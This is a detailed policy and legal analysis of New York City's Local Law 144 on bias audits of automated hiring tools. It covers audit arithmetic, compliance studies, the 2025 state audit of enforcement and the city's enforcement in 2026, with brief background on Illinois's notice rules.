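The notice duty lacks detailed rules. On 15 May 2026 the Illinois Department of Human Rights' *Artificial Intelligence in Employment* (2026) announced a proposal for when and how employers must give notice. Its covered uses included the analysis of facial expressions or voice in interviews. According to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by another employment law firm, the draft would have required employers to disclose the product and its vendor, the decision it influences, the data it collects, the types of job involved, a contact person and the right to request a reasonable accommodation. Some vendors would have shared these duties. The department has temporarily withdrawn the proposal.

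This would have given the hotel applicant much more information than the 2019 act does, including the name of the software. But on 2 June the department postponed the rules, citing a need for "continued collaboration with other state agencies", and set no new date. The statutory duty to give notice still applies, but until the department adopts rules, employers must decide for themselves what an adequate notice contains.

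## New York City's hiring-audit law: what an employer must do

New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that use certain software, which it calls automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. These employers must get an independent bias audit of the software every year and publish the results, but the law does not forbid any result. Illinois now forbids employment software that has a discriminatory effect, though it does not require employers to measure that effect.

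### From the 2020 bill to the 2021 law

City council member Laurie Cumbo sponsored the bill, which was introduced on 27 February 2020. That day, Bloomberg Law's *NYC Council Bill Would Regulate Use of Algorithms in Hiring* (2020) called it an early city-level response to "hiring robots". The bill mainly regulated the sale of the tools. According to JD Supra's *Watch For Proposed NYC Legislation Limiting the Use of AI in Hiring*, a vendor would have needed a bias audit from the past year before selling a tool in the city, and would have had to offer the buyer a free audit every year.

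The council passed a different version on 10 November 2021. Mayor Bill de Blasio returned it unsigned in December, and it became law. The table compares the earlier bill with New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) and the city's rule implementing it.

| | February 2020 bill | 2021 law | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the audit | The company selling the tool | The employer or employment agency using it | As in the law |
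| Groups measured | Every group that city discrimination law protects, including by age and disability | Sex and race or ethnicity | The same, plus combinations of the two |
| Tools covered | Statistical systems that automatically filter candidates | Tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement | Only tools whose output is the sole, heaviest or overriding factor |
| Notice to candidates | Within 30 days after screening | At least ten business days before | As in the law |

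The change to the notice helped candidates because they now learn about the tool before it scores them. The other changes narrowed the bill or moved the duty away from the company that built the tool.

Critics had asked for vendors and employers to share the audit duty. *Re Int 1894-2020 Sale of automated employment decision tools* (2020), a letter from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, and other organisations, pointed out that an audit before sale cannot settle whether a tool discriminates, because that depends on who applies for a particular job and only the employer has that data. The council moved the whole duty to employers. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law by researchers who worked with 155 students, gives as one reason that a city can regulate employers within its borders more easily than software companies based elsewhere. The study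 also found a drawback, since employers and their auditors usually have no access to the tool's training data or inner workings.

Employers generally do not collect data on applicants' disabilities, caregiving duties or sexual orientation, and other laws can make it risky to ask. The council therefore changed the groups to the categories in the EEO-1 form, a federal report in which employers count their staff by sex and by race or ethnicity.

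The critics also objected that the bill had no penalty for selling or using a tool that an audit had found to be biased, and the council never added one.

### Which tools count

The law defines an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that produces a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Calculators, spreadsheets and junk email filters are exempt. The definition alarmed lawyers for employers. Freedberg, Ray and Paretti warned in *New York City Enacts Law that Hinders Use of Automated Tools* that the law would make a "broad swath" of software difficult or even impossible to use.

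The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, then had to decide what "substantially assist or replace" meant. It published drafts in September and December 2022 and held a hearing on each. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives three ways for a tool to meet the test. An employer must:

- rely on the tool's output alone, with no other factor
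- give the output more weight than any other single criterion
- use the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a person's judgement

Suppose several employers buy the same résumé-scoring tool. Whether the law covers them depends on how they use the score.

| Use of the score | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The employer rejects everyone below a cut-off without reading the applications | Yes, it relies on the score alone |
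| The score counts for 40%, experience for 30% and a written test for 30% | Yes, the score has the most weight |
| The three criteria count equally | No, the score does not outweigh the others |
| A recruiter picks candidates, but a low score cancels her choice | Yes, the score overrules her |
| A recruiter sees the score beside the résumé and gives it no fixed weight | Probably not, because nothing shows that it outweighs the rest |

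The last row probably describes many workplaces. *Null Compliance* found no vendor offering a tool that fully replaced human judgement in hiring, so in practice the law's reach depends on the phrase "substantially assist". Two employers can use identical software on similar applicants, yet only one may need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the score. A rejected applicant cannot see that weight, and an employer can take its tool outside the law by changing the stated weight.

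The rule's test is broader than the "solely" test in Illinois's race-reporting duty and Article 22 of the GDPR, but narrower than the test in Canada's directive.

A second condition is that the computer must at least partly choose the inputs or their relative importance, to make its predictions or classifications more accurate. If a human resources manager decides that five years' experience is worth ten points, the rule does not cover the resulting score, even if it determines who gets an interview. The rule also excludes tools that only transcribe or translate. The December draft would have also required developers to have refined the model through cross-validation or separate training and testing data. According to Mondaq's *NYC issues final regulations on automated employment decision tools law*, the final rule dropped that requirement and so covers more tools.

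*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law covers screening at any point after someone applies for a specific position, not only the final decision. It does not cover software that searches a résumé bank or chooses whom to invite to apply. Such software therefore needs no audit under this law, even if it never shows a vacancy to qualified women.

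### The employer's duties

The law applies if the job is at an office in the city at least part of the time, or if it is fully remote but attached to a city office. An employment agency located in the city is covered as well. Before using an AEDT, the employer must:

1. Make sure that an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit of the tool within the past year, and repeat this every year that it uses the tool.
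2. Publish the date and a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website, together with the date when it began using the tool. The summary must explain where the data came from and give the number of applicants, the pass rate and the impact ratio for each group. It must stay online for at least six months after the last use.
3. Notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which job qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

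The employer must also disclose, within 30 days of a written request, what type of data the tool collects, where the data comes from and how long the employer keeps it, unless its website already gives this information.

A candidate can easily miss the notice. The employer may email it or put it in the job posting, but it can instead post a general statement on its careers page that doesn't mention any particular position. Once that statement has been up for ten business days, the employer can use the tool for every later vacancy without waiting again. A New Jersey resident applying for a job in Manhattan has no right to a notice, even though the same tool scores her application.

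The notice must explain how to request a different selection process or a reasonable accommodation, if one is available, but the rule does not require the employer to offer a different process. A disabled candidate may have a right to an accommodation under other laws. Other candidates who object to the software may have to accept it or not apply. The employer does not need their consent, whereas Illinois requires consent for AI-scored video interviews.

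The civil penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and for each additional one on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later violation. Each day of using a tool unlawfully is a separate violation, as is each failure to give a required notice. Counting one violation a day, an employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days would owe between $14,500 and $44,000. *Null Compliance* calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, also counting one violation a day. It notes that the law is unclear about whether violations multiply with the number of tools, job postings or applicants, so an employer can't easily estimate the cost of ignoring it.

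### Who may audit, and with what data

An independent auditor must be able to judge the tool objectively. Auditors cannot have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, even in a previous job. During the audit, they also cannot work for the vendor or an employer using the tool, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city does not license or approve auditors. A vendor may commission an independent audit and share it with its customers, but the employer is still responsible for making sure there is one.

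The auditor normally has to use historical data, meaning records of real candidates whom the tool has assessed. One employer may not have enough of them, so the rule offers two alternatives:

- **Pooled data** combines the records of several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own records or has never used the tool before.
- **Test data** is any other data, such as records created for the audit. It is allowed only when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and the summary must explain how the auditor obtained it.

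The department has not defined "statistically significant" or set standards for test data. An employer with three years of ample records may not use test data, but it may rely on a pooled audit if it adds those records to the pool.

### Selection rate, scoring rate and impact ratio

The required arithmetic is short. For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates how often each group beats it:

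- selection rate = people in the group who move forward ÷ people in the group who applied
- scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ people in the group whom the tool scored
- impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 300 women.

| | Applied | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
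| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 60 | 20% | 0.67 |

The ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. The tool passes two women for every three men among equal numbers of applicants.

The auditor repeats the calculation for each race or ethnicity and then for each combination of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Hispanic women. If a tool sorts people into types, such as leadership styles, the auditor repeats all of these calculations for each type.

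The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median, so it may not show a gap among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. The required calculation still gives 1.00 if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, even though women then reach interviews at a third of the men's rate.

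### The four-fifths guideline

US employment regulators treat an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a warning sign of disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The women's ratio in the example is 0.67. To reach 0.80, the tool would have had to pass 72 women, 12 more than it did.

The guideline is a rule of thumb, and regulators also consider whether chance could explain the difference. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* describes the usual test, which divides the gap between the two selection rates by the variation expected by chance in groups of that size. A result of 1.96 or more counts as statistically significant. The example gives about 3.0. If only 12 of 40 men and 6 of 30 women had passed, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the test would give about 0.9, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

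A low impact ratio does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer can defend a tool by showing that it measures something the job requires.

Local Law 144 uses the guideline's arithmetic but sets no threshold. The department's published answers confirm that the law does not require an employer to act on an audit's results. The employer in the example can publish a ratio of 0.67, keep using the tool, and publish the same ratio a year later. One of the rule's illustrations, an audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. That sample has only 12 Asian women, and the rule does not require a significance test to help readers interpret the ratio.

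Discrimination law still applies to the employer, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. A published impact ratio of 0.67 for women could support a rejected woman's lawsuit. No federal body has promised employers protection for figures they publish under a local law. *Null Compliance* points out that an employer with a poor result therefore has a reason to keep it private or to decide that its tool is not an AEDT.

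Federal pressure on employers may also be weakening. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes the Trump administration as attacking the protection against disparate impact. A 2025 executive order directed scrutiny at the legal theory behind the four-fifths guideline. City law separately prohibits practices with a disparate impact.

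### How the choice of data can hide or create a gap

A hiring tool can produce equal averages for men and women, and for Black and white applicants, and still treat some combinations of race and sex badly.

| | Men passed | Women passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Total | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

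The selection rate is 40% for each sex and each race, so the impact ratios for sex alone and race alone are 1.00. But the rate for Black women and for white men is 30%, and the highest rate for any group is 50%, so their ratio is 0.60. An audit under the New York rule would reveal this disparity because the rule requires ratios for combinations of sex and race.

The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, with a justification, but the summary must still give the group's size and pass rate. In the rule's example of an audit of a résumé-screening tool, the lowest ratio is 0.789, for Native American women. An auditor could omit that ratio because they are only 17 of the 2,571 applicants, under 1%. There is a good statistical reason to omit it, since one more success among the 17 would raise it to about 0.90. But members of a small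 group may then never have a usable figure.

Pooling several employers' records is riskier, because it can change the answer in either direction.

| | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 (0.67 for men) |
| **Bank and warehouse pooled** | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Hotel | 150 of 300 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
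| Airline | 10 of 100 | 30 of 300 | 1.00 |
| **Hotel and airline pooled** | 160 of 400 | 80 of 400 | 0.50 |

The bank's gap disappears when the auditor adds the warehouse's records. The hotel and the airline each treat men and women equally, but together they appear to favour men because more women applied to the airline, which rejects most applicants. The bank could lawfully publish the pooled ratio of 1.00, because the department does not require employers in a pool to hire for the same kind of job.

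Pooling results across positions can hide adverse impact in some of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* examined about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics scored for 156 employers, using online games that applicants play. Across all applications, the tool recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers looked at each position separately, they found that the tool had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions with enough data and on Asian applicants in 5.3%, using a significance test and a correction for testing many positions at once. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the pattern was roughly like a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs. The study recommends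 that auditors measure each position separately.

*Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of a public employment agency in Barcelona, found a similar problem between the stages of hiring. Women were 51.5% of the people registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, which suggested no significant gap. But in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs the ratio was 0.786, and pay gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. The study argues that a New York-style audit would have cleared the system. That goes slightly too far, because a New York auditor would measure the tool's own selections and might have found the shortlisting gap, though the rule does not require a breakdown by salary.

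Missing answers can have as much effect as pooling. Applicants do not have to state their sex or race, and the department does not allow auditors to infer either. In the example of 400 men and 300 women, if 100 of the rejected women left the question about sex blank, the audit would count 60 successes among 200 women. Their selection rate would be 30%, the same as the men's, and the ratio would rise from 0.67 to 1.00. The only sign of this would be a line in the summary recording 100 people of unknown sex.

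Blank answers can also make a gap appear where none exists. The tool could have passed 90 of the 300 women, matching the men's 30%, while 50 of the women who passed and 50 of those who didn't left the question blank. The audit would then show 40 passes among 200 women, a rate of 20% and a ratio of 0.67.

In the pymetrics data, race was missing for about 60% of applicants. The rule sensibly bans inferring it, since guessing race from a name or address produces errors of its own. Employers must publish the number of unknowns, so careful readers can see the gap, but the rule sets no limit above which an audit becomes invalid.

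### What the audit does not measure

The required audit does not test for discrimination by age or disability, both of which the 2020 bill would have covered. Disability would be hard to add because candidates often do not report one, which makes such discrimination notoriously difficult to detect, according to *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology* (Stoyanovich, 2020). Stoyanovich, a computer scientist who had served on the city's algorithms task force, cited reports that online personality tests rejected people with depression or bipolar disorder who had the right skills. Comparing pass rates cannot reveal this if nobody records who has the condition. Direct tests of the software, such as checking whether people with different disabilities can use it, would not depend on applicants' answers. The civil rights groups had asked for accessibility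 testing in 2020.

Age is easier to determine, because many employers could calculate it from a date of birth or graduation year. But the law doesn't require the audit to cover age, so an employer can publish a complete audit of a tool that rejects most applicants over 50.

The audit also does not test whether the tool predicts job performance. Stoyanovich asked for audits to show whether a tool picks good candidates better than a coin flip, and whether the characteristics it uses are relevant to the job. The council required neither. Software that chose applicants at random would usually do well on the required calculations, since with enough applicants every group would pass at about the same rate. An employer's main legal defence to a discrimination claim is that the tool measures something the job requires, and a woman who reads that her group's ratio is 0.67 will not learn whether it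 does.

The requirements in the law and the rule are minimums, so an auditor may also test each position, age group or prediction, but the employer has no duty to pay for the extra work.

### The rule in 2026

The city has not changed the rule since 2023. In August 2026, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page listed the original law, the 2023 rule and the answers from June 2023, with no amendment.

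The department has been writing other rules about AI. In October it proposed requiring companies that use automated customer service to say so and let customers speak to a person (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). In a November alert, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale lists that proposal and one on hidden fees as the department's pending rules, and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools because it expects stricter enforcement. The department has also agreed to most of the recommendations in a state audit of its work on Local Law 144. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, describe changes to how it handles complaints and reviews audits, while the definition of an AEDT and the required calculations stay the same.

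## New York City's hiring-audit law: compliance and enforcement

Few employers have published the bias audits that Local Law 144 requires, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. State auditors concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was ineffective. No penalties under the law are publicly known.

### The search by 155 students

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices of 391 employers. According to *Null Compliance*, the researchers listed companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, added the country's top 100 providers of internships, removed businesses based far from New York, and picked 391 at random. The students searched as job applicants might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked every document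 the students found and discarded those that were not audits or notices.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit and a notice. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers email to applicants. That may be why seven employers seemed to have an audit but no notice.

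The 5% figure is probably high for employers in general, because the researchers' pool included employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot search that summer. However, the students missed at least two audits, which employers sent when Consumer Reports emailed them to check the results. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, and hiring software may be more or less common in shops and warehouses.

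The notices and audits were hard to find even for people trained to look for them. Students clicked through 17 pages on average in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit, often without success. Employers put the documents in page footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus and downloadable files, among privacy policies, diversity reports and financial audits. Only 31% of the documents that students flagged as possible bias audits were bias audits.

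### Who decides whether the law applies

Each employer decides whether its software is an AEDT and does not have to disclose the decision or its reasons. Outsiders cannot check the decision, because it depends largely on how much weight the employer gives the software's score. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City.

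*Null Compliance* uses the term in its title for cases in which an outsider finds no sign of compliance but lacks the information to call it a breach. The employer is either complying or not, but the public can't tell which. The study lists seven possible reasons for a missing document, and the right-hand column of the table shows how the law's requirements apply to each.

| Why a searcher finds no audit or notice | Is the employer complying? |
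|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | Yes |
| It uses an AEDT but does not know about the law | No |
| It uses a tool and has decided that the law does not cover it | Only if it is right |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | No, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | No, if it is still using the tool |
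| It sends the notice by email or post | Yes as regards the notice, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly not, because the audit summary must be clear and conspicuous |

In all seven cases, a rejected applicant sees a careers page with no audit posted. If she asks the employer, it can answer that a recruiter makes the final decision. Even if that is true, the law may still apply, because it also covers a score that outweighs every other criterion. Students found several statements telling applicants that the company did not rely "solely" on such tools, which is not enough to exempt it from the law. One employer posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that its tool was not an automated employment decision tool (AEDT).

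That last employer may have published an audit that the law did not require. Cautious companies sometimes do so, and audit firms have a reason to encourage them. So the 18 audits are not a reliable count of the employers that the law covers, and nobody knows the true number. The search therefore cannot establish the compliance rate, which would be 90% if the law covered 20 of the 391 employers and 9% if it covered 200.

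The researchers suggest defining an AEDT by its purpose, which would remove the employer's discretion. The law would then cover any system that turns applicants' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Applicants would have the same protection whichever employer used the tool. Some employers would have to pay for audits of scores that their recruiters barely look at, an expense the department's narrower rule spares them. The broader definition still seems better, at least for large employers, because outsiders can check so little under the present test.

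### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits*, a 2025 FAccT conference paper by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, analyses every audit the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group. The team found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations. One report can contain several audits, for example of different tools or types of job.

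Collecting the audit reports took hundreds of hours over more than a year, because the city keeps no central list. The researchers searched careers pages, job advertisements, privacy policies and the websites of audit firms. They also had to save copies as they went, because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. One report disappeared before they saved it.

The audits identified in the paper covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies. The paper compares this with an industry finding that more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applications. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since much of that software only stores and sorts files and would not need an audit.

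Some possible breaches are visible in the documents. The researchers could not find the required date of first use for 86% of the audits. They found new 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 employers that had published one in 2023, although the law requires a yearly audit. The other 12 may have stopped using their tools, or the researchers may have missed their new reports. An enforcement agency could follow up on these cases by email.

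Other weaknesses in the audit reports are legal or nearly so. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real candidates, 16% used test data, and the source of the data in the rest was unclear. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and another set of test data produced exactly the same pass rate for every group. Neither dataset provides much evidence of how a tool treats real people.

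JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of HireVue's tools that seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling data from several employers is lawful, but a reader of JetBlue's audit usually cannot tell how many of the applicants had applied to JetBlue.

### Impact ratios and missing answers

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below the four-fifths guideline of 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race or ethnicity, alone or combined with sex. When Gerchick and colleagues treated each breakdown as a separate set of results, 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of those, a group of non-white applicants had less than four-fifths of the white applicants' rate, and the rest showed no clear pattern.

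*Null Compliance* reports a much more favorable result, with only nine of 386 ratios below 0.8. The results differ partly because the 53% counts every audit with at least one low ratio, and a complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity and 14 for the combinations. The later paper also covers another year of audits.

Many audits calculated the impact ratio differently from the rule. Dividing by the highest group's rate cannot produce a ratio above 1, yet 54% of the audits reported at least one. Auditors seem to have disagreed about which groups could be used for comparison. A lower comparison rate raises every ratio. For example, a group with a pass rate of 36% has a ratio of 0.72 against a best rate of 50%, but 0.90 against a rate of 40%.

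Blank answers, which can hide a gap or create one, were common. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits the unknowns far outnumbered everyone else. To show what this could hide, Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far each ratio might move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

- lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applied + unknown)
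- highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

Suppose a tool passes 120 of 400 men (30%) and 54 of 200 women (27%), and 100 more applicants did not report their sex. The published ratio for women is 0.90. If all 100 were women the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 54 ÷ 300, or 18%, and the ratio 0.60. If all 100 were women the tool passed, the rate would be 154 ÷ 300, or about 51%, and women would be the favoured group.

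On this calculation, 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even the milder result means a published ratio above 0.8 is often weak evidence of equal treatment. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool passed, which the rule does not require.

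Some companies described their results in sweeping terms. One vendor claimed that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version of its audit seemed to omit the number of applicants in each group. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even though most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

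### Audits that employers paid for and did not publish

The published audits probably also overrepresent tools with favourable results. In interviews for a companion study to *Null Compliance*, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below the four-fifths threshold for some group. Several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit.

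Audits that clients kept private are the best available evidence that some employers are breaking the law. Those clients had accepted that they needed an audit, which removes the doubt about whether the law covers them. They may keep the results private if they stop using the tool, but they break the law if they keep using it without publishing a summary. The interviews do not show how many clients withheld their results or whether they went on using their tools.

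The student researchers found one possible case. An employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories, then taken it down before the study began. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not reply when the researchers asked.

Employers can risk less money by withholding a bad audit result than by publishing it, since a discrimination case that relies on a published impact ratio can cost far more than the city's fines.

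### The state audit of December 2025

The state comptroller's office, which also audited city agencies' own use of AI, examined how the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The fullest public summaries come from two firms that serve employers. Timko and Schmidt wrote one for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, including the HireVue audits with repeated results. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises companies on compliance, published the other, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Both firms gain clients when employers fear enforcement, but their accounts agree on the main findings.

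The department acted mainly on complaints, and it received very few. The auditors tested whether complaints were reaching it by calling 311, the city's information and complaints line, and posing as people with a complaint about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Operators often sent callers to other agencies, and one told the caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The city's system did not record most of the calls as complaints about AEDTs, and the department's website had no clear instructions for filing one.

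The auditors then looked at the department's only known attempt to review a batch of employers, which had examined 32 companies and identified one problem. The auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same 32 companies, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted their results. According to DLA Piper, the department decided whether companies had complied without using its own enforcement workbook or consulting the city's technology office, which could have advised on technical questions.

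The 17 violations are only potential, because the auditors did not have the final say on what the law requires. One company may also account for several of them. But differences of interpretation alone cannot explain the gap between one and 17. Some of the faults, such as a missing date, would be obvious to anyone who compared the web page with the rule.

The 32 companies reviewed came from publications by the Cornell researchers and the ACLU. All of them had already posted an audit, so neither review could find employers that used a covered tool but posted nothing. Even among these 32 companies, the department missed most of the apparent problems.

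Sources disagree about what else the department could have done. *Null Compliance* argues that the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative or to demand documents. The comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows the department to look for violations, but that it rarely did. They suggested starting with public records, such as discrimination cases brought by the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, which sometimes name employers or vendors that use hiring software. The department needs no special power to read these records. WilmerHale also notes that the department's commissioner has subpoena authority.

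### The department's reply

The department told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to write clear instructions for complaints, train staff across its divisions, track each case from start to finish, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and software demonstrations in its investigations.

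The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. It also would not commit to fully investigating the potential violations the auditors had found, though it said it might look at selected cases.

In the department's defense, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that it was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". She said the law had passed in the last month of Bill de Blasio's mayoralty, with no new money to build that expertise (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had also held roundtables and told community groups and business associations about the law, which Mayuga called an "education-first approach". She said there had not been many complaints.

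DCWP did lack staff. In budget testimony to the council in 2026, it said that only 387 of its active employees were dedicated to its own work. But it also reported more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations in the previous year, so it does look for breaches of other laws without waiting for complaints. Checking whether a few dozen employers have posted this year's audit would take little time by comparison, and the department has now agreed to make these checks.

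The department's claim to have seen no evidence of widespread breaches is harder to accept. It waits for complaints, loses most of them and reviews only employers that have already published audit results, so it would see little evidence whatever the true rate of breaches. The researchers and auditors have not proved that breaches are widespread either. But the department had the means to find out more, and it rejected the two recommendations that would have helped most.

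### Why rejected applicants do not complain

To file a useful complaint, an applicant has to know that software scored her, that a city law covers such software, and that the employer has no valid audit or failed to notify her. She also has to find out that the department is the right agency to contact.

The notice is supposed to supply the first of these facts, so the system depends on the employer having already obeyed part of the law. Suppose two companies use the same unaudited tool, but only one tells applicants about it. Its applicants can look for the audit, fail to find it and complain. Applicants rejected by the other company have no reason to suspect a violation. The company that broke both rules is therefore less likely to face a complaint than the one that broke only one.

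Better telephone routing would help the first applicant but not the second. The same goes for clearer instructions and trained staff, which make up much of what the department has agreed to.

The law also gives applicants little reason to complain. *Null Compliance* notes that it contains no private right of action, so an applicant cannot sue over a missing audit. Any penalty goes to the city, and a successful complaint would not get the applicant an interview. An audit might also show that the tool had treated her group fairly.

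Complaints work better when victims can see the harm. In February 2026 DCWP announced that CMP Employment Agency had to pay $2,266,500 in civil penalties and more than $979,600 in restitution for charging job seekers illegal advance fees. People who pay a fee know how much they paid and to whom, and they want it back. DCWP is also responsible for protecting people rejected by an unaudited tool, who have nothing similar to report.

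### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine took charge of the department in January 2026 under Mayor Mamdani. He had led consumer protection at the FTC under President Biden and had a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The department began the year with what DCWP (2026) called a "compliance blitz", sending notices that reminded various industries of their duties and the penalties for ignoring them. It then sued a delivery company and its chief executive for alleged wage theft, and helped obtain a settlement of more than $5 million from food delivery platforms.

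The hiring-audit law does not seem to have been one of Levine's early priorities. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), a law firm's review of Levine's first three months, covers hidden fees, subscriptions, gig workers and employment agencies, but does not mention Local Law 144. Levine's best-known concerns about algorithms involve prices and pay. In an April speech, *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), Levine warned about companies using personal data to set each customer's price and each worker's pay.

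There are no publicly known penalties under Local Law 144 from 2026, nor any new guidance or bills to amend it. The department may have sent warnings or settled cases without announcing them. The public could see almost nothing of earlier enforcement either. Timko and Schmidt report that the state auditors found enforcement actions rare and poorly documented, with no follow-up to make sure employers had fixed the problem.

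In November, however, WilmerHale reported that the department had more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, and listed algorithmic decision-making among the department's areas of scrutiny. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine gave a speech shortly before the City Council's 5 October hearing on AI, setting out a strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for such enforcement. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a September report on AI regulation by the New York City Public Advocate, an elected watchdog, still cites the law as a first in the nation.

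The department could do much without a new law. It could ask employers with a 2023 audit but no later one whether they still use the tools. It could also send large employers notices like those it sent other industries in January, asking which hiring software they use and how much weight they give its scores. Employers might refuse to answer or describe their practices too favorably, but a written answer would commit them to claims that an investigator could later check.

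Other changes would require the council to act. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all audits in one place. A register would end the long searches and stop employers from overwriting old results. It would not reveal employers that wrongly decide the law does not cover them, unless they also had to file a statement that they are not covered.

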